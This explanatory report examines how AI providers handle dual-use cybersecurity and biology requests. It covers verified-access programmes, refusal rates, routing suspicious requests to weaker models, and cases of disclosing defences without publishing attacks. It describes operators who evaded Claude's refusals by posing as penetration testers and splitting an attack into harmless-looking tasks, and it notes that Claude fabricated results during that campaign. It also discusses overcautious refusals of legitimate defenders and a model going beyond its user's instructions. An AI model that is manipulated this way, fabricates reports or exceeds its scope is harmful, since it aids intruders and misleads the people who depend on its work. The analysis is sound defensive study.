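In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the practical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

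Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but Anthropic says the operators used role-play to get around this. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Security firms carry out such tests, called penetration tests, by attacking a customer's systems with permission, and a real tester would have asked Claude for many of the same things. The group also relied mostly on standard open-source testing tools, so its software didn't distinguish it from a real tester either.

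The claim was only part of the deception. The group had built a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the program kept track of the whole attack. This is the request segmentation that Linder and colleagues describe. Anthropic does not report what happened when the operators made the same requests without the false claim, so we can't tell from its account how much the claim helped. In the later experiments by Saebo and colleagues, claims about the user made one model more permissive and another less permissive.

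This group did face something like Bianco's penalty. It had to invent a cover story, build a program to hide the purpose of its requests, and accept that Anthropic might notice. Anthropic eventually noticed because the attack went on for so long, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. But this was a weakness of the model rather than a safeguard, and defenders have to check Claude's work for the same reason.

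The group may have thought the deception was worthwhile because the hosted models of 2025 were so much better than anything it could run itself. With the open-weight models of 2026, a group in the same position might not bother to deceive anyone.

After the campaign, Anthropic improved the classifiers it uses to detect cyberattacks. It has not said whether this led to more refusals of legitimate requests. Stricter classifiers could easily have that effect, and honest testers would then be refused because attackers had posed as defenders.

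### How often this happens

None of these reports gives a rate. Hugging Face wrote that the models refused "a large part" of its work, but didn't disclose how many requests it sent or how many failed. An analyst who rewords a refused question and carries on has no reason to publish anything, and neither does one who gets all the help she needs. Hugging Face's experience became widely known because the intrusion was extraordinary.

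False claims are even harder to count, because an account that makes one successfully looks like a penetration tester's. The one campaign Anthropic disclosed may have been almost the only one if it catches nine in ten, or one of many if it catches one in a hundred. Anthropic can also see only the use of its own models. ESET and Socket can count the samples they find of malware that provokes refusals, but they would need records from the defenders' scanners to know whether any of them worked.

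The sources also have reasons to emphasise particular dangers. Cisco and ESET sell security products. Anthropic was describing the misuse of its own model and presented the case partly as an argument for using Claude in defence. Security teams could provide better figures by recording their own refusal rates, as Bianco suggests, especially if they also recorded how long each refusal delayed them.

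### The same text from either side

Hugging Face's investigators and the spies had opposite experiences, but in both cases the safeguards had to assess text whose sender was unknown.

Suppose a safeguard sees only the wording of a request, and 80 out of every 100 attackers' requests have the same wording as 80 out of every 100 defenders' requests. The safeguard can refuse the 20 that only attackers send and accept the 20 that only defenders send, but it has to treat the other 80 alike. To stop 90 of the attackers' requests, it must refuse 70 of the 80 that match, and it then refuses 70 of the defenders' requests as well. In general, if a share *o* of the wording overlaps and the safeguard refuses a share *R* of attackers' requests, it must refuse at least

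*R* + *o* − 1

of the defenders' requests, or none if that number is negative.

| Overlap in wording | Fewest defenders' requests refused when 90% of attackers' are |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% |

A better classifier can approach these figures but not improve on them. An attacker can make the figures worse by increasing the overlap, as the spies did when they copied the language and tools of penetration testers.

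A defender has less control over her wording. Hugging Face's investigators had to include the intruder's commands in their requests to find out what those commands had done. They could have added that they were investigating a break-in, but the spies could have said the same. With GuardBreaker, the attacker makes a defender's request look more like an attacker's by putting forbidden words into a file that the defender will later submit.

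The wording of a request does carry some information. Hugging Face wanted an explanation of commands that had already run, whereas the spies wanted Claude to run commands against live targets. A model that can use tools could be stricter about requests to run commands, particularly if it has no evidence that the target's owner has agreed. This would not stop an attacker who only wants someone else's exploit explained.

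A provider can also use information from outside the request. Anthropic caught the spies by noticing a sustained pattern of activity, but only after they had broken into several organisations. Its investigators then used Claude extensively to analyse the large amount of data from the case. Ten months later, Claude models refused to do similar work for Hugging Face. The comparison is imperfect, because the models were different and Anthropic has not said whether its staff worked under the same safeguards as its customers. But Anthropic did not have to judge from the text of a request whether its own investigators were genuine.

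## Deployed rules for who may see the attack side

A provider needs a rule for which requests to answer from people it doesn't know. The rule can depend on the request's topic, its technical content, the user's stated purpose, or the user's verified identity. Most providers use a mix of these.

Rules based on topic are the easiest to apply. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, list what Anthropic's safety checks block on Claude Fable 5: offensive hacking techniques such as building exploits, laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms in the life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's thinking. They call the checks "deliberately conservative". An attacker can't get past such a rule by giving a more convincing reason for asking, but the rule also blocks many honest users because laboratory methods are a large part of ordinary biology.

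A rule based on stated purpose has the opposite weakness, because attackers can get past it by keeping quiet about their plans. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to hold passwords, copy them, and erase the record of the visit. All three models refused when the request opened with a malicious statement and complied when the same request didn't. A provider can still sensibly refuse anyone who announces a bad purpose, since few defenders will do so by accident. A claim to have a good purpose is much weaker evidence, because the spies who used Claude Code made one too.

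### Rating what a request would do

Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, proposed in February 2026 that providers judge the technical content of a request instead. Their framework rates each request on five dimensions and ignores the user's stated purpose.

One of their examples is a harmless request for a model to review an organisation's DNS configuration. DNS, the domain name system, is the directory computers use to find websites and mail servers. The model should suggest settings that make forged directory entries and forged emails easier to detect, or write a report on the tradeoffs if it is unsure how the settings would affect performance.

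| Dimension | What it measures | Rating of the DNS request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were an attacker | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer takes | Practitioner, with about 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant |
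| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users send such requests | Quite uncommon |

Each dimension has four or five levels. For contribution, the lowest-level example is checking private code for typing errors, which gives an attacker nothing. Scanning the same code for common flaws is a minimal contribution, and writing exploits for those flaws is a meaningful one. At the top level, the model also finds targets on the internet and attacks them.

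Linder and colleagues estimate harm for each answer from how bad the attack would be and how much the answer raises the attacker's chance of completing it. Contribution and complexity indicate the size of that increase. If an answer could serve several attacks, the provider can use the average harm or the worst case. They estimate the value to defenders across all users, so it depends on both defensive benefit and frequency. Complexity also matters here, because an expert answer gives a novice defender something she couldn't have produced herself.

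The framework leaves the provider to decide how much benefit justifies how much harm when it turns the ratings into a policy. Linder and colleagues sketch three such policies. The strictest allows a request only if the risk is low and the benefit is at least moderate, so it blocks the DNS request. The other two use all five dimensions and allow it.

The strict policy is flawed because it is based on how bad an attack could be, regardless of whether the answer would help with it. If a successful attack would do 1,000 units of damage and the answer raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.0001, the expected extra harm is only 0.1 units. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block many useful requests.

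The framework can separate requests that look almost alike. For example, two requests ask how to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category, but the experts rated the Windows request low in risk, fairly simple and quite common, and the Cisco request medium in risk, expert-level and uncommon. The hospital technician's question about malware that survives a restart is close to the Windows request, so a provider using these ratings could well decide to answer it. But an attacker who sent the same words would get the same rating. The framework helps a provider decide whether an answer is acceptable to give to both people, but the provider can't use it to identify who is asking.

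It also lacks an estimate of how many attackers send a given request. If ten honest users make a request each day, it matters whether one attacker also makes it or fifty do. Linder and colleagues suggest adding this estimate as a sixth dimension, along with a distinction between explaining an action and carrying it out.

The framework has so far been tested only while the experts were building it. They wrote and rated requests, looked for pairs with identical ratings that seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the dimensions until they found no obvious counterexample. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* reports only minor disagreement about contribution but calls the frequency ratings highly subjective. It gives no rate of agreement between experts, and it does not test whether the ratings predict harm or whether a program could assign them to new requests. The levels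 also seem unsettled, because the paper describes three per dimension but some examples in its appendix carry labels that its definitions don't include.

### Verified access in late 2026

Even when two people send the same request, a provider can find out who they are. OpenAI calls its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, an "identity and trust-based framework". With GPT-5.5, the scheme reduced refusals for verified defenders doing work such as sorting reported flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. OpenAI explained at the time that it still blocked credential theft, evading detection, keeping malware on a machine, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two levels of access within Daybreak, its wider cyberdefence programme.

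Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level until October 2026 and now has three. Both companies' schemes cover red teaming, in which a team has permission to attack an organisation's systems the way a real intruder would.

| Level | Who can qualify | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the separate cyber safeguards |
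| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved users whose authorised work includes exploit development, red teaming or advanced research on flaws | Cyber models trained to refuse less |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking reported flaws |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, red teaming and exploit development |
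| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |

Higher access levels have stricter entry requirements. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual needs a photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and an organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also provide one piece of professional evidence, such as recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE catalogue. An organisation's own red team must provide evidence of its employer's security programme, among other things. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new application for Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Cloudflare tested Claude Mythos Preview, move to this level without new approval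 for current models.

Even at the highest level, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. An approval may also cover fewer uses than its level allows. In September, before the change to three levels, Anthropic sent a successful applicant an email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that limited the approval to the uses described in the application.

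Both companies monitor what approved users do. Anthropic normally requires these users to let it keep their data, and has people review requests that its automated checks flag. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage that they control. These arrangements matter to a hospital because its incident logs may contain patient details or working passwords. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls, along with identity checks, account security, restrictions to approved uses and legal attestations. Its August announcement does not specify a retention period or which records the company keeps.

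For biology, Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to the company's most capable models for their own research and development. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes both programmes as ways to adjust safeguards in dual-use fields, each with its own entry criteria. Approval for cybersecurity does not relax the biology safeguards, so a hospital whose security team has access would need separate approval for a virology laboratory.

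### Models trained to refuse less

Removing the safety classifiers around a model doesn't stop the model itself from refusing requests. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, to accept more high-risk requests and to do better at specialised security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often four setups responded to requests about advanced tasks, such as linking several exploits together or getting around a login.

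| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

In OpenAI's test, removing the separate safeguards raised completion by only half a percentage point, and the model itself usually refused. Saebo and colleagues, by contrast, found that separate controls caused nearly all the refusals by closed models in their tests. Both results can be right, because a classifier that blocks a request first hides what the model would have done. For this kind of work, a provider that wants to help verified users has to change the model as well as remove the separate safeguards.

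OpenAI chose advanced tasks that mostly fall outside Daybreak Blue's purpose, so the 2.0% does not measure ordinary defence. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, however, describes the requests as ones that defenders usually make while analysing code or looking for flaws. OpenAI does not say how often Blue refuses a technician cleaning an infected computer, or how many requests the test contained. The score measures whether a model responds, not whether its response is correct.

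All four figures come from OpenAI's own test, and TechRadar could not verify them. OpenAI's other results are more mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol, the general model, at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, but Sol did better on another under standard conditions. Sol also scored higher at finding and reporting flaws, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A defender who needs a clear explanation for her colleagues might do better with Sol, if it doesn't refuse the request.

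OpenAI used the cyber model to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Google fixed the problem, which now has an entry in the CVE catalogue. The fix and the entry are some evidence from outside OpenAI that the model can find a real and important flaw, but they don't show how often it does so or how many false reports it produces.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how far a customer's identity can outweigh the content of a request. A user asks for a program that gets past a computer's protection for stored passwords and reads data saved by the browser. Sol, with or without Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber both refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. The request closely resembles the credential theft that OpenAI had listed as blocked a few months earlier. Because both red teams and thieves may need such a program, the provider is relying on its knowledge of the customer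 and on the customer's promise to attack only systems whose owners have agreed.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026, and says it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) summarises two news accounts that differ on what the model did with the Linux operating system. CyberScoop reported that it developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch reported that it scanned for 948 potential issues and prepared patches for them, in a project that cost 1.2 million dollars, or nearly 1,300 dollars per issue. A potential issue with a patch is a much weaker result than a working exploit, so readers can infer little about the model's ability from the number alone.

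### Passing a request to a weaker model

A provider can also answer a suspicious request with a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If they flag offensive security work, such as writing an exploit or running a penetration test, Opus 4.8 may answer instead. (In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, requests to Opus 5.5 went to Opus 5.) Dual-use questions to Opus 5.5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Opus 5. OpenAI has used the same method, and in May 2026 its *Cyber Safety* named GPT-5.2 as the model that received high-risk traffic.

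The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a defender can trigger a switch to a weaker model by uploading an intruder's log. In Anthropic's apps, she sees a notice and a label showing which model answered, and the conversation stays with the weaker model. If she switches back, the same log may trigger the classifiers again. Software that calls the model directly switches automatically only if its developer has set that up, so an unattended defence agent may stop working.

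The notice matters because a defender who doesn't know she has received a weaker answer may trust it too much. Anthropic originally planned to make Claude less effective when users asked for help developing leading language models, without telling them. Willison reported that Anthropic apologised after heavy criticism and made those switches visible too.

The protection depends on what the older, weaker model can do. If the open-weight GLM-5.2 is about as good as Opus 4.8, as Fortune's source claimed, an attacker whom Anthropic passes to Opus 4.8 gains little he couldn't get by downloading GLM-5.2, which is a good reason to let Opus 4.8 answer. But in the tests by Saebo and colleagues, Opus 4.8 refused low-risk proofs of concept more often than high-risk ones. A defender with a modest request could therefore lose access to the better model and then be refused by Opus 4.8, while an attacker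 with a more dangerous request would be somewhat more likely to get an answer.

Anthropic does not give error rates for these switches, but its billing rules suggest that false alarms are more common for cybersecurity than for some other categories. It charges for some requests about biology, the development of language models and attempts to copy Claude's reasoning, even when its classifiers block them before the model has written anything. It says this is because false alarms are rarest in those categories. It doesn't charge for blocked cybersecurity requests.

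False alarms can also increase after a safeguard fails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the company's response after Amazon reported a way around the model's protections. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but it still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. If the work was routine defence, the stricter classifier will also send some honest defenders to the weaker model.

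### Who gets in, and how soon

Verified access could help large companies but leave a small clinic with a model that won't explain the malware on its computers. Anthropic has partly addressed this by opening Defense Access to individuals on its ordinary paid plans. An organisation must confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, and that it replaces its software's digital keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it must use authentication that resists fake login pages and stop using long-lived keys. A competent technician could probably arrange this for a small hospital, but Red Team Access requires much more, including background checks and control over the devices staff use.

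A small organisation can also hire someone who has access. OpenAI's partner programme lets approved security firms use its cyber models on customers' systems, and the customers receive the findings but not the model. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) counts 16 named partners. Anthropic similarly requires managed services to give customers finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not raw output. A clinic therefore gets an expert to interpret the results, but only if it can pay for one. Help Net Security adds that the safeguards on OpenAI's programme vary with each contract. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company offers defenders 1 billion dollars in credits, but these don't cover the wages of the staff who would use the model.

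Other applicants have trouble for reasons unrelated to size. For a time, developers who used Claude through the coding tool Cursor had nowhere to apply. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a developer of security software complained that Claude blocked most prompts. Anthropic referred the developer to Cursor, which was still preparing access for its larger customers. Anthropic has since opened two levels to users of outside platforms that support the programme. It also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. An honest defender may be able to do very little about the laws of their country. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

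Speed matters most to people who apply only after a break-in. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but the longer reviews are running late. In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) promised a reply within seven business days. If Hugging Face had discovered its intruder on Monday 13 July and applied that day, a two-day review would have left it investigating without that access until Wednesday 15 July, the day before it announced the break-in. Seven business days would have taken it to 22 July, and two weeks to 27 July.

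Organisations can apply in advance, and Defense Access explicitly covers incident response. A hospital can get approval before an incident and test the access on old malware. This works for organisations that know they need it, which are often the ones that already have a security team. Providers could offer the others a short emergency approval, limited to explaining files and logs from a computer the applicant controls. Attackers who want someone else's malware explained would still seek this approval, but it would give them much less than a model that writes exploits.

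### Refusals after approval

Approved users may still be refused help. Anthropic warns members that its safeguards may block permitted work while it refines them. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model built for approved specialists, had a completion rate of 57.3%, turning down more than two in five of OpenAI's test requests, and OpenAI says security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. The rise to 95.0% addresses much of that complaint for users of Daybreak Red, if OpenAI's test resembles their work, but doesn't help those on Blue.

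There is little independent evidence on this point. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates from leading models, but it gives no number. Saebo and colleagues measured refusals carefully, but with ordinary accounts. A useful test would send the same defensive requests through ordinary and verified accounts, repeat each request several times, and check the answers as well as the refusals.

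Administrative requirements can also block access. On most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator has to assign access to particular staff or projects after approval. For Red Team and Specialized Access on its developer platform, every administrator counts towards the user limit. If an organisation adds even one user too many, it loses access in all its projects until it removes someone.

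### Stolen accounts and misused ones

An attacker who can't pass an identity check may try to steal the account of someone who has. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login and are much harder to trick than a person typing in a code. The keys don't protect against an intruder who already controls a verified user's computer, or an approved employee who misuses the model.

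Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares verified access to the laws that require American banks to identify their customers. Those laws also made banks liable for what malicious customers did with their money, even if the banks chose not to look. By the same reasoning, a provider should do more than check identity. Both companies combine identity checks with monitoring, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if a member breaks its policies.

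Verification can still greatly reduce the share of attackers among users. Suppose one sender in a thousand is an attacker, and verification admits nine in ten defenders but only one in 50 attackers. About one verified user in 45,000 is then an attacker. With no other information, the provider should refuse a verified user's request only if an attacker would do about 45,000 times as much harm with the answer as a defender would lose without it, compared with 999 times before verification. But the attackers who get through are likely to be the most capable ones, and they get a model that refuses very little. The average harm per attacker therefore rises, which could cancel much of the benefit of having fewer attackers.

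Identity checks also don't stop a model from going beyond its user's instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards bring risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and advises customers to run security work in isolated environments without open internet access. According to The Vanguard USA, GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation modelled on the summer's break-in at an online code repository, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI reports better adherence to limits, but this result comes from its own internal tests.

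### When attackers can go round the gate

The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers told TechCrunch the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Their complaint is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well. If an attacker can get a working exploit from a model on his own computer, a provider's refusal to write the same exploit for a verified defender barely slows the attacker down.

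Restricting access may still delay attackers on tasks that only the best hosted models can do. If open-weight models trail by six months, a provider that restricts a new ability can keep it from many attackers for roughly that long, while verified defenders look for flaws and repair them. The delay is much less useful if software companies don't release fixes or hospitals don't install them in that time. Anthropic says it matches its safeguards to each model's capabilities, which fits this reasoning as long as it also loosens them when open-weight models catch up. After that, a restriction mostly affects defenders who can't run a model of their own.

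## Cases: sharing a defence without publishing the attack

Verified access limits who can ask a model about an attack. Researchers who have worked out an attack must decide what to publish. If they withhold too much, nobody else can check that the defence works.

### AI-redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check for sequences that resemble those of known toxins and pathogens. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing for a workshop on AI and protein design. They used AI tools to redesign ricin, a plant poison, so that the protein's sequence would change but its structure would stay the same. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, the DNA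 companies' screening let through virtually all of the redesigned sequences. The Tech also reports that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council came to the workshop and told the researchers that they probably shouldn't distribute their report.

They treated the problem as a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker has not yet had a chance to fix. For ten months they worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and makers of screening software to improve the screening. Jacob Beal, who works for one of the software makers, asked whom they could safely tell. They decided to include anyone who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since keeping it secret from them would achieve little.

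The larger study that followed tested more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins on four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Study* reports. The resulting paper in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), reports that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original proteins, but did not fully fix the problem. Because the study was done on computers, it can't show whether any of the variants would have been poisonous.

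Before publication, the researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to release. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise. *Science* published the finding and the general results, while a nonprofit called IBBIS keeps the sensitive data and code in tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must state their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Those approved sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality requirement. IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to keep the scheme running. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed such an arrangement.

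Outsiders can therefore check the repair, but only with permission from IBBIS, which employs one of the study's authors and received money from Microsoft. IBBIS may still let critics in, but they would have more reason to trust a gatekeeper that had no part in the study.

The arrangement did not hide that redesigned sequences had passed the screening. In Bostrom's terms, that fact is an idea hazard. Microsoft dates a preprint of the work to December 2024, ten months before the *Science* paper, and says it delayed disclosure until DNA companies had widely adopted the patches. Any DNA company still running the old software became easier to exploit once the news was out.

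In a later, harder test, largely the same team (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*) cut 5,505 sequences for hazardous proteins and about 1,000 for harmless ones into pieces and ran them through the patched software. Two of the four tools did about as well on most lengths of piece as they had on whole sequences. Of the other two, one missed too many hazardous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but different versions from the same makers did better. In the earlier study, at least three of the four tools had caught each of the redesigned sequences in this test when it was whole, so the result is weak evidence of how many designs the tools miss altogether.

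The paper identifies the tools only by number. An attacker who reads it can't tell which tool is weakest, but neither can a DNA company that wants to buy the best one. IBBIS again holds the detailed data. Wittmann and colleagues also warn that software that looks for resemblance will fail if AI tools become able to design working proteins that hardly resemble natural ones. They cite a laboratory study which suggests that current AI tools may not be able to do this. The study used harmless proteins as stand-ins, which made it possible to test the claim without making a toxin.

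### A warning with nothing to patch

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that a model for discovering medicines could also generate poisons. Such a model normally penalises molecules it predicts will be toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, explains that the researchers made the model reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers published the result as a warning but withheld the operational details.

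Nobody made the molecules, so the predictions remain untested. The review defends the narrower conclusion that people can easily redirect a model built to design medicines. It argues that the danger doesn't depend on whether these particular molecules are as toxic as predicted. That is a reasonable point about redirection, but the amount of danger does depend on how accurate the predictions are and whether an attacker could make the molecules.

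Publishing is harder to defend here than in the protein study. The protein researchers could warn a few software makers and wait for a repair, but no patch would have fixed drug-discovery models already in use. Publication gave a would-be poisoner an idea, but it also gave the people who build such models a reason to restrict access. The idea was simple enough that many model builders could have thought of it themselves, so secrecy might not have lasted long.

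Withholding the details also had little downside in this case, because a sceptic can check the main claim without them. For example, a chemist could make a model reward bitterness, which designers of medicines usually try to avoid, and see how quickly it proposes bitter molecules. The protein study's claim was about particular screening products, so a harmless test like this can't fully replace access to the data.

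### Hashes that prove what a finder knew

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a software flaw tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details later, usually after a fix or an agreed deadline. Until then, outsiders have to take the finder's word that the flaw exists. The finder can give them something to check later by publishing a hash of the written details, which is a short string of characters computed from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and any change gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct an unknown text from its hash alone.

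Suppose the security adviser wants to be able to prove in June that she already knew in March which of the eight doors was weak. In March she writes "The weak door is number 6", calculates the sentence's hash and publishes only the hash. In June, once the owner has fitted a new lock, she publishes the sentence, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one from March.

This fails as described because a burglar can hash all eight possible sentences in March and see which one matches. The adviser can prevent this by adding a random 40-digit number to her sentence and keeping the number secret until June. The burglar would then have to try up to 8 × 10^40 texts.

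She could also cheat by publishing eight hashes in March, one for each door, and revealing only the one that turns out to be right. Her client should therefore count the hashes and ask about any she never reveals.

Anthropic uses hashes for flaws that its models find. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) presented the model's security skills. Anthropic could give few details because more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objected that the model's 244-page system card (the developer's report on the model) did not include a count of newly found flaws, a list of CVE numbers or a false-positive rate.

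Anthropic (2026) now publishes a dashboard with counts and a ledger of hashes. Each hash covers the details of one finding, and the public sees more about that finding as disclosure proceeds.

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer is told | The hash and a commitment date |
| After the maintainer gets the report | Also the status, the discovery date and ratings of severity |
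| After the disclosure window closes | Also an identifier, the project and the type of flaw |

On 2 November 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 94.2% of those. This answers part of the complaint about false positives. But Anthropic hired the firms and gave priority to serious flaws, so the rate may differ for the other candidates. It also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review.

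Withdrawn entries keep their hash and stay in the ledger, so Anthropic can't quietly drop its mistakes. The commitment date is weaker evidence because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day anyone calculated or published the hash. An outsider who wants to prove when Anthropic knew something should rely on a dated copy of the ledger that someone else saved.

Calculating a hash takes almost no work. Most of the effort goes into human review, which Anthropic says limits how fast it can report flaws. The ledger reveals little about any one flaw, because an attacker who sees a new entry marked "high" doesn't know which project it belongs to. If a company with only one product kept such a ledger, attackers would learn from every entry that the product had another flaw. Anthropic's published entries also show which projects its models have found flaws in before, and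 attackers may search those more closely.

A hash can't show that a finding is correct, however. Until Anthropic reveals the details, outsiders have to trust the company and the firms about the thousands of unpatched flaws.

### Zero-knowledge proofs that a flaw exists

A zero-knowledge proof lets a finder convince someone of a claim now without revealing the evidence. Suppose the owner of the building locks all eight doors, keeps the keys and waits in the lobby, where he can't see any of the doors. The adviser starts outside. If she walks into the lobby a minute later, he knows that at least one door opens without his keys, but not which one or how she opened it.

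Software needs a mathematical version of this demonstration, and *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that provides one. The finder and the person she wants to convince first agree on a program and on what counts as a flaw, such as writing data outside the memory set aside for it. Cheesecloth turns the program into a very long list of arithmetic checks that only a real run that triggers such a flaw can pass. The finder supplies the input that triggers the flaw, in a form the other person can't read. Their computers then exchange messages until the other person is convinced that the hidden input passes the checks.

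These messages include random challenges, which a cheat would be very unlikely to pass. If each challenge caught a false claim half the time, for example, a cheat would pass 40 in a row less than once in a trillion attempts.

Cuéllar and colleagues tested Cheesecloth on three old flaws that were already public and had widely available fixes.

| Program | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
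|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 5,000 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 1.3 million | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

The proofs ran on a computer with 128 processor cores and 2 terabytes of memory. The OpenSSL proof covered a run of 1.3 million simple steps, which an ordinary processor finishes in roughly a thousandth of a second, but the proof took many millions of times longer. FFmpeg also needed some preparation by hand. These research results from 2023 show that the method can work on real software, but not that a security team could use it routinely. Because the proof is a live exchange, the finder would normally have to repeat it for each person she wants to convince.

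The other person learns which program is flawed, what type of flaw it has, and an upper limit on the number of steps needed to trigger it. In the building example, the owner could similarly time the adviser and rule out doors that were too far away. The OpenSSL proof also reveals a maximum length for the malicious request and something about the kinds of instruction involved, but not which feature contains the flaw.

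Even a proof that a flaw exists, without its location, may be too much to publish. An attacker with a capable AI agent might give up on a program after a week of finding nothing, but if he knows it has a certain type of flaw, he has good reason to continue. Cuéllar and colleagues want to help people who report flaws to a vendor and are ignored. They could use a proof to convince customers that the danger is real, and a hospital could then disconnect the affected machines. The hospital could not repair the flaw without knowing where it is.

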